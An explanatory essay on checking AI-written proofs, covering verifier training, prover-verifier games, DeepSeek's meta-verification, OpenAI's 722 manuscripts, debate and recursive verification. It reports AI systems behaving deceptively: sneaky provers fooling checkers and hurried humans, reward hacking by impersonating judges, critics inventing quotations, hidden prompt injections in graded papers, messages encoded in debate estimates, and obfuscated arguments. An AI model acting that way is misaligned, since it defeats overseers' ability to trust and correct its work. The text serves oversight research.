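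One remedy is to keep a second checker in reserve, never let the AI learn its verdicts, and use it once, on the final proof. If it also misses 10 per cent of flawed proofs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, its acceptance again raises the probability that the proof is correct from 50 to 91 per cent.

The overseer can also have every proof read several times. Three independent readings would miss only 1 flawed proof in 1,000, and an AI with 100 attempts would get a flawed proof accepted about 10 per cent of the time. But readings can share a weakness, just as kernels can. If 2 per cent of flawed proofs contain a mistake that every reading would miss, 100 attempts will include at least one such proof 87 per cent of the time, however many times each proof is read.

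### What training examples can guarantee

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out how many examples a developer needs to train a checker. Their simplest case starts from a finite list of candidate checkers, one of which is perfect. The developer collects proofs labelled with their first faulty step, if they have one, and picks any candidate that makes no mistake on them. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of proofs survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the developer can be confident of having excluded all such candidates after

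m = (1/ε) × [ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ)]

examples, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a million candidates, a 1 per cent error rate and 99 per cent confidence, this comes to about 1,840 labelled proofs, which is surprisingly cheap.

The guarantee covers only proofs from the same source as the examples. When a checker flags step 7 of an AI's proof as faulty, the AI may rewrite that step and try again, and the rewritten proof no longer comes from that source. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty proof, no matter who wrote it or how many attempts they made.

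The amount of training data a trustable verifier needs depends on how many correct proofs each problem has. If there are only a few and the developer has them all, the same formula applies, with m now counting problems. Any step that departs from these proofs then serves as an example of a wrong step, so the verifier also learns to reject any valid proof the developer left out.

When problems have many correct proofs and the developer has only one for each, Balcan and colleagues use a more cautious method, which accepts a proof only if every candidate checker that fits the examples accepts it. The perfect checker is one of those candidates, so the method never accepts a faulty proof, but it may reject sound ones. For a million candidates, their bound is about 69 million examples to keep wrongful rejections below 1 per cent. They also show that in the worst case the number of examples needed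 grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

Research mathematics resembles the case that needs more data, since a theorem may have countless proofs. The theory also assumes that the list of candidate checkers includes a perfect one, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Still, it shows that a persistent prover can fool a checker that has a low error rate on a test set, and that preventing this may require far more data.

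### Helpful and sneaky provers

A developer can also train a checker against an AI that is rewarded for fooling it. Anil and colleagues, who introduced these prover-verifier games, found that the game favours sound checking if the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the problem and the prover then responds. If the prover has to commit first, the verifier can exploit any pattern in the prover's messages. A prover rewarded for getting a "yes" every time then does best by sending messages that carry no information, a failure they call "flood-the-zone".

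Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried the idea at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was usually a much smaller one. Each round of training went as follows:

1. They trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds.
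2. They told the prover, problem by problem, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. In the helpful role, they rewarded the prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, they rewarded it for incorrect solutions that did so.
4. They added the prover's new solutions to the examples for the next verifier.

For comparison, they trained another prover solely to get the right answer. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

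The contractors found the helpful prover's final solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model. It solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They had trained the helpful prover to convince a small model, and were surprised that this also made its work clearer to people.

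Unfortunately, the deception also carried over to the contractors, who became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, the procedure that produces an AI that explains clearly also produces one that is better at misleading hurried readers.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers and counted how many training steps they needed to fool them. This count is more informative for an overseer than an average error rate because it measures how much searching a checker can withstand. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round. Longer searches might have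 produced successful attacks against either group.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they accept that poorly chosen training settings may also explain the result.

To avoid the legibility tax, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the problem-solving to one model and trains another to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. The rewritten solutions seemed clearer and the system lost no accuracy, but the experiments did not include human readers. A rewritten solution may also depart from the original, as OpenAI's Lean translation did.

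### Language models that grade proofs

The 2024 experiment relied on known answers, which open problems do not have. Even a correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) therefore trained a language model to grade whole proofs without a reference solution.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an earlier model and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it, with more reward the closer its score came to the mathematicians'. They then trained a prover to earn high scores from the verifier.

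They report that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. When they asked a prover to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found a mistake. They therefore made part of the prover's reward depend on assessing its own work honestly.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. At 512 revisions a round, it could try more than 8,000 proofs of a single theorem.

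With this much selection, one reading of each proof would not be enough. A subtle flaw that escapes a single reading 90 per cent of the time escapes 64 independent readings only 0.12 per cent of the time. But if all 8,000 proofs had such flaws, about ten would still pass every reading.

Human experts then marked the best proofs and judged that the system had completely solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from a Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues say that the fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and that the model could usually identify the real faults in its other attempts. This is good evidence that the grading works on competition problems. But even a perfect record on 20 accepted proofs would be compatible with an error rate among accepted proofs as high as one in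 seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

These results do not measure how often a grader accepts a flawed proof of a research theorem, which is the number an overseer most needs. Competition scores mix the prover's ability with the grader's. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested graders more directly with expert-checked solutions, some sound and some with marked errors, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Performance varied across models and subjects, and human experts still did better than the best model tested on some tasks.

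Recchia and colleagues also point out that most such research checks only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge can correctly reject a flawed proof by objecting to a valid step. It would then score well without having found the flaw, and there would be little reason to expect it to do as well on harder proofs.

A language model can also follow instructions hidden in the text it is grading. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper that contained a request for a favourable AI review, in tiny type coloured to blend into a graph. The publisher retracted the paper. If a model follows such an instruction once, it may well do so again in 63 more readings.

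### Checking the criticisms

DeepSeek's first verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, in which another model checks the verifier's criticisms. Experts graded a set of the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned from them to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's new reward was

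reward = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the criticisms

A report with invented faults now received little reward even if its score was right. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, which made their criticisms more trustworthy, but the scores were no more accurate than before.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, and the verifier had already been trained to score well with it. Some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly, just as a prover can learn what a verifier scores highly.

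Meta-verification is useful partly because checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw. If the criticism is that line 12 divides by x − 1, which is zero when x = 1, the reader knows where to look. A meta-verifier can therefore filter out false alarms, which makes it practical to read a proof many times. If each of 64 readings has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a sound proof, at least one will do so 96 per cent of the time. If the meta-verifier rejects 98 per cent of the false alarms, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 6 per cent.

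Shao and colleagues used this to grade new training proofs automatically:

1. The verifier reads the proof several times.
2. If a reading reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the report counts if most assessments support it.
3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reading produces a valid criticism, the proof gets full marks.
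5. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its grades "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no error rate with that claim.

The meta-verifier can remove false alarms, but it checks only the flaws that the verifier reports, so it can't help when the verifier misses a flaw in every reading. The flawed proof then gets full marks and becomes a training example that teaches the next verifier to accept the same flaw. More readings help only if the verifier is likely to notice the flaw in at least one of them.

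Shared blind spots are a particular risk in this system, because each new prover began as a copy of the verifier and a single model did both jobs in the final experiments. Many mathematicians believed that a continuous curve must have a definite slope at most of its points until Karl Weierstrass published a counterexample in the 1870s. A model with a false belief like that might rely on it in a proof, miss the error when checking the proof, and dismiss a correct objection. Kirchner and colleagues' equal-sized verifiers did not become more robust, which fits this worry. An overseer would do better to use checkers with different training, include some people, and send doubtful steps to a formal checker.

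### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and an updated citation.

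Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. The difference matters because, if an internal audit caught the mistake a day after publication, it could have done so before the papers were published.

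A weak verifier can recognise a wrong sign once it looks at the right line. This one still survived whatever checks came before publication, so even a routine step can go unchecked. It also invalidated three manuscripts at once, so an overseer can't treat errors in related papers as independent, because a manuscript that borrows a lemma from another also takes on any doubt about that lemma.

The three withdrawals amount to 0.4 per cent of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and revisions together to 2.4 per cent. Both figures count only what someone had noticed within a day, so neither is an error rate. There were still only three withdrawals in late November, according to Infobae, but this is reassuring only if people had read the rest carefully. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts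 in his field, thought seven were relevant and found just one with a formal check. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of these results to be correct or fixable but some to contain possibly serious mistakes.

Experts could get a better estimate by thoroughly reading a random sample of the manuscripts. If they found no serious error in a sample of 50, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 6 per cent of all the manuscripts had serious errors that such a reading would reveal.

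But some manuscripts are hard even to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". Someone has to check that criticism to find out whether it is correct.

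According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI also selected the manuscripts, giving the model roughly 4,000 problems and publishing the results it judged significant enough. The number of problems matters because more failed attempts can mean more flawed proofs for a reviewer to miss. Suppose the model found sound proofs for 600 problems and wrote flawed ones for the other 3,400. A reviewer who missed 10 per cent of flawed proofs would pass 340 of them, so more than a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, about one in twenty would be wrong. The real proportion may be much lower, since the model may have reported failure on most of the problems it couldn't solve.

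Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would help outsiders judge how strong the selection was. Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised questions and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to Scientific American about this. If the mathematicians are right, even a trustable verifier of the kind Balcan and colleagues describe would offer less protection. Its guarantee covers most problems from an outside source, but a prover that picks its own problems may choose ones the guarantee doesn't cover.

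About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November, so more than half still depended on fallible readers. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have started with roughly 300 results whose formal statements they needed to inspect, and treated the rest as unrefereed claims.

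## Debate: judging a long argument from one step

An overseer who doesn't have time to read a long argument could ask a second AI where to look. If the second AI is rewarded for exposing mistakes, the overseer may need to read only the step that AI objects to. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AIs on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

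In the basic game, two AIs each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which of them told the most useful truth. That AI wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this is true in any particular setting.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument without listing everything relevant to the choice. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the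 score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues studied how far debate could extend a judge's reach by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can answer only questions in P, the class defined by that time limit. If one AI supplies certificates, the judge can also confirm "yes" answers to questions in NP. If a second AI argues against the first, the judge can decide whether some statement survives every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every" to the questions the judge can decide.

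Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of exchanges in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

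Counting primes is one example. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose a prover claims 26. The judge asks for the count in each half of the range, and the prover answers 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. A critic finds that the second figure should be 10 and picks that half. The prover must now divide its 11 primes between 50 to 74 and 75 to 99, and the critic again picks a part with a wrong count. After at most seven halvings, they disagree about a single number, perhaps 91, which the prover has to call prime. The judge multiplies 7 by 13 and rules for the critic. With numbers up to a trillion, the same game takes 40 halvings.

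The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that a winning strategy may exist without any AI being able to find it. They also doubt that even a superhuman AI could solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. They think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned than from raw computing power. If so, the theorem describes what a judge could referee without describing the debaters that training would produce.

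### Twenty-five halvings

Halving also works on a derivation. Suppose one has 17,374,215 lines, as many as the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but is written in prose, so no program can check it. A prover says the conclusion follows from the premises, and a critic disagrees.

1. The prover states everything it has established by the middle line that the second half needs.
2. The critic picks the half that contains the alleged error.
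3. They repeat this with the chosen half.

Reading every line of the proof would take 24 years, but the debate narrows the dispute to about 17,000 lines after 10 rounds, 17 after 20 and one after 25. The judge reads that line, along with what the prover says it had established before and after it, and decides whether the step is valid.

The prover must commit to each midpoint before the critic chooses which half to attack. Otherwise, a prover defending a false conclusion could choose the midpoint to suit the attack. If the critic attacked the first half, the prover could choose an obvious truth, which would make that half sound. If the critic attacked the second half, the prover could choose the false conclusion itself, which would leave nothing to prove in that half. No single midpoint works against both attacks, because if the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, then either the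 midpoint doesn't follow from the premises or the conclusion doesn't follow from the midpoint.

The critic must also be able to find the error. If only one line is faulty and the critic picks halves at random, its chance of reaching that line is less than 1 in 16 million. A critic with an independent 90 per cent chance of picking the right half in each round still reaches it only 7 per cent of the time, because it has to be right in all 25 rounds.

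*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a flaw is especially easy to hide in an argument in which every part must hold. If a long derivation has one faulty line, a critic who checks a line at random will almost always miss it. The paper compares this with a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the prover has misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support. A critic who checks one of those at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a lie.

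They also prove a lower bound for the case where the only way to learn whether a line is valid is to examine it. To judge the 17-million-line derivation correctly 90 per cent of the time, both when it is sound and when it is flawed, the critic and the judge must together examine at least 13.9 million lines. Debate therefore moves the work of reading the derivation from the judge to the critic rather than removing it. The 2018 theorem assumes a critic that can tell which part is flawed, so it does not hold for obfuscated arguments, in which no party can find the faulty step.

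Finally, the judge must be reliable on single steps, including those that a clever opponent would choose. A judge who misjudges one line in 10,000 would misjudge about 1,700 lines of this derivation. A dishonest critic that could predict which ones might steer the debate to a sound line that the judge will reject. This risk is lowest if every step is routine.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 version, the honest AI may need an impractical amount of computing power to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. They describe a protocol by its limits on each honest debater's running time, the verifier's running time, and the number of questions the verifier asks people.

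Completeness now means that if the right answer is "yes", the honest prover wins against any critic with probability at least c, which is above 1/2. Soundness means that if the right answer is "no", no prover beats the honest critic with probability above s, which is below 1/2. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the verifier's time grows at most linearly with the lengths of the input and of a question to a person. The number of such questions must grow more slowly than the input, and ideally should not grow at all.

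The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The debaters predict what a person would say, while the verifier asks a real person, so only the verifier's questions take up human time. The black box is also why the theory needs two debaters. Classical theorems show that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, but these theorems can fail when the computation includes a black box.

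The table gives Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main results for a task that takes T steps, ignoring constant factors. S is the amount of memory the task needs, and l is the length of a question to a person.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
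| Cross-examination, when people's answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the halving protocol, the verifier reads the state of the computation at each midpoint. In a mathematical proof, that state includes every earlier lemma that a later line might use, so it could be nearly as long as the proof. Cross-examination avoids this by having the prover write out all T steps, the critic name one, and the verifier check only that step. The parties may also question separate copies of each debater, and these copies cannot coordinate their answers.

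The last row covers questions on which people disagree. In one example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one as flawed. It must estimate what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If the critic objects, the verifier asks a group of people, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of such debates. If the debate is repeated independently 101 times, the honest side has about a 98 per cent chance of winning the majority.

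K measures how much the final answer can shift when people's answers shift slightly. If people become very slightly less likely to approve each line of a T-line proof, the chance that they approve every line falls by almost T times as much, so K is about as large as T. For a long proof, the theorem's limit on the number of questions is then higher than the number of lines. Debate can therefore save a lot of work on a long proof if everyone agrees about each step, but this theorem doesn't guarantee any saving if people's judgements vary.

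Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit their results to arguments that a person with enough time could check by reading the whole transcript. They leave open what happens if human judgement is wrong about some of the questions.

### How many bits the judge must read

A later paper counts only the judge's reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide every case correctly. For problems with an n-bit input and a yes-or-no answer, they prove these bounds:

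| Problem or judge | Bits the judge must inspect |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on every input bit | At least log₂ n |
| The same, but the judge may use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time | At least log₂ n − 3 |
| A circuit with s logic gates computes the answer | At most log₂ s + 3 |
| The problem is in PSPACE/poly | At most a constant times log n |

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a short hint for each input length. Conversely, every problem that a judge can decide with as few bits as the last bound allows is in this class.

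The third bound comes from cross-examination. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to identify that gate, then three more for its output and two inputs. If each of the 17,374,215 lines were a gate, the critic's message would take 25 bits, one for each halving, and the judge would read 28 in all.

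A judge can't do much better. One who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can look at fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. So if k is below log₂ n, there is an input bit that the judge never reads in any debate, even though the answer may depend on it.

The judge in a debate must query at least around 20 bits when the input is a million bits long, and needs at most 63 for a circuit with 10^18 gates. *Debate is efficient with your time* slightly understates the requirement when it says that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and bits are a poor measure of human effort, because a person may need an hour to understand the one line in dispute.

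### What the judge has learned

Suppose the judge reads the last disputed line and finds it valid. On its own, one valid line in 17 million is almost no evidence that the rest are valid. Its value depends on how the critic chose it. Suppose the derivation is as likely to be sound as flawed, the judge never errs on a single line, and the critic leads the judge to a flaw, if there is one, with probability f. After the line passes,

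P(sound, given that the line passes) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − f)) = 1 / (2 − f)

| Critic's chance of exposing a flaw | Chance that the derivation is sound |
|---|---|
| Almost 0, as with a random line | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

The judge could read the same line in every row, so the extra confidence comes entirely from what the judge believes about the critic's ability and its incentive to expose errors. If the critic tends to miss the same errors as the prover, or the two cooperate, f may be close to zero, and the judge could not tell this from the line. An overseer therefore needs evidence about the critic, such as how often it finds planted flaws.

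If the line is wrong, the judge can see the mistake without trusting the critic. But the mistake refutes only the prover's argument. For example, a prover could correctly claim that there are 25 primes below 100, but wrongly say that 16 of them are below 50 and 9 are above. The critic would win even though the claim is true. To conclude that the claim is false, the judge has to assume that a prover with a true claim would have defended it correctly.

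Someone who reads the whole derivation needs neither assumption. If they overlook a flaw 10 per cent of the time, they end up 91 per cent confident, the same as a judge with a critic that finds 90 per cent of flaws. But the reader has also seen every lemma and can use them elsewhere, while the judge has seen only one line and 25 midpoints, most of them close to that line. If the line is faulty, the midpoints are doubtful too, because the critic needed only one error and had no reason to mention others.

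The debaters also have some control over what the judge learns besides the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that many different sets of true statements can lead to the same correct verdict, so an AI can choose among them for its own purposes. They study the 2023 protocol for variable human answers, which has to tolerate small errors in the prover's estimates (1 in 600 when K is 1). A prover can shift each estimate slightly within this tolerance to encode an unrelated message and still win. The amount of encoded information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the judge's transcript contains the whole message.

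Holland and colleagues measure this in Shannon's bits, which don't account for how hard a message is to decode, so a weak judge might not notice the message or be able to decode it. They propose comparing the prover's estimates with human answers over many rounds, which makes a persistent bias easier to detect but gives the verifier more work.

### Experiments with weak judges

In one small experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters competed to convince it. Later experiments have used language models as judges and have usually shown them the whole question and answer. These experiments test whether a critic helps a weak judge, but not whether the judge could safely check one step and skip the rest of the argument.

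*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate gave better results on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Debate also gave better results than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but this comparison was mixed on the other tasks, including mathematics and logic.

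Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judges labelled a stronger model's answers to programming and logic puzzles as right or wrong. In consultancy the model defended its own answer, and in debate a critic also assessed it. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

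| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant | 82%, 31% |
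| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique was nearly as useful as a full debate.

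Those models had not been trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When they rewarded a lone prover for convincing the judge, it learned to cheat. By 60 per cent through training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

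With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The prover's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be correct. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the last two figures, and accuracy held up as training continued.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach the AIs to exploit the judge. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the prover's solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. A rebuttal from the prover helped here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding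 a critic only for convincing the judge of the truth, and it learned slowly. These results are evidence against the assumption that refuting a lie is always easier than telling one.

Debate may help human judges more consistently than AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people corrected their judgements through debate, while the effect on AI judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

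A judge's mistakes may do more damage in training than in a single debate. In ordinary online learning, where a learner predicts one label after another, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a constant times d × k if the judge errs in k rounds. Real training may go better than these worst cases, but an overseer can't assume that a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time will train an AI that is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

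## Recursive verification: splitting a claim into parts

A debate follows one path through an argument and leaves the rest unread. An overseer with enough assistants could instead get someone to check every part, even if nobody reads more than a small piece of the whole. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs by a similar division of labour, which they called amplification. Applied to a proof, it might work like this:

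1. The prover states its claim and five lemmas.
2. The overseer checks only that the claim follows if all five lemmas are true.
3. The overseer gives each lemma to an assistant, who may be a person or a trusted AI. The prover supplies five smaller lemmas for it, and the assistant checks only that these imply the larger one.
4. Other assistants do the same with the smaller lemmas, until the lemmas are simple enough to check directly.

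After four levels of splitting, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 claims, each with its own check. The overseer carries out one of these checks, reading six statements, and has to trust the assistants for everything else.

### An error budget for 781 checks

If each of the 781 checks has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999^781, or about 54 per cent.

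The harm this does depends on the proof. If the proof is sound, the only possible error is a false alarm, so the assistants would reject 54 per cent of sound proofs unless someone checked their objections, as in DeepSeek's meta-verification. If exactly one step is faulty, only the assistant who checks that step can catch it, and that assistant has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing it. This is most worrying when the assistants also have to think of the lemmas, because any of the 781 may then introduce a mistake, and the finished argument has a 54 per cent chance of containing at least one.

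To bring that chance below 1 per cent, each check would have to go wrong less than once in about 78,000 times. Few people are that reliable, but a group can be if three assistants check each claim and the majority decides. The majority is then wrong about 3 times in a million, and the chance of any wrong majority in the whole tree falls to 0.23 per cent. This takes 2,343 checks instead of 781.

### What extra checkers cannot repair

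The calculation for majority votes assumes that the assistants' errors are independent. If a tenth of their errors are common to all of them, the chance of at least one such error in the tree is 7.5 per cent, however many assistants vote. The shared fraction may be much larger if the assistants are copies of one model.

People can also share a bias. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always thought that claims with a negative tone were improbable. Geoffrey Irving replied that systematic bias can make the result unsafe even if people check every branch of the tree. He called this a big issue and hoped to find protocols that withstand some kinds of bias.

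Voting doesn't help with an ambiguous lemma either. The overseer may read the lemma in one sense when checking that it implies the claim, while the assistants confirm it in another. Every check is then correct, yet nobody has proved the claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters made vague statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The proposed remedy was to save a copy of an AI debater when it made a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy would not have seen the later arguments, so it could not choose a meaning to fit them.

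The argument itself can also be redundant. Suppose any three of the five lemmas are enough to establish the claim, and each lemma has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false. The argument then fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If the claim needs all five lemmas, the argument fails 41 per cent of the time. Empirical arguments often have more evidence than they need, but most mathematical proofs need every lemma.

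### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far, we have assumed that a competent assistant can check any lemma they are given. A dishonest prover can violate this assumption by choosing lemmas that nobody knows how to check. Barnes and Christiano called the result an obfuscated argument. It contains a false step that neither side can identify, even though both may know that the conclusion is wrong.

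Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody knew how to factor. In a slightly adapted version, a dishonest prover claims that the number is prime and offers two lemmas:

1. It has no factor from 2 up to X.
2. It has no factor from X up to its square root.

The prover chooses X so that the smaller factor is as likely to be below it as above. An honest critic can run a remainder test and be sure that the number is composite, so it knows that one lemma is false. But it can't tell which one without knowing roughly where the factor lies, so it has to guess. The prover then splits the range the critic picked in the same way, and after 20 rounds the critic's chance of still being in the right range is less than one in a million. If the debate goes on until a single possible factor is left, the judge will almost certainly divide by it, find a remainder and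 rule for the prover.

In the prime-counting debate, the critic could always find the wrong half because it could count the primes itself. Here the critic has a good reason to reject the conclusion, but one unrelated to the steps of the prover's argument.

The critic could present its own proof instead, by showing the result of the remainder test and proving that the test never calls a prime composite. The prover can then reply as the critic did, that some step must be wrong but it can't tell which. This leaves the judge with two arguments and no identified flaw in either. Every step of the honest argument passes inspection, and so does almost every step of the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge has to check so many steps that it would probably find a flaw in the dishonest one.

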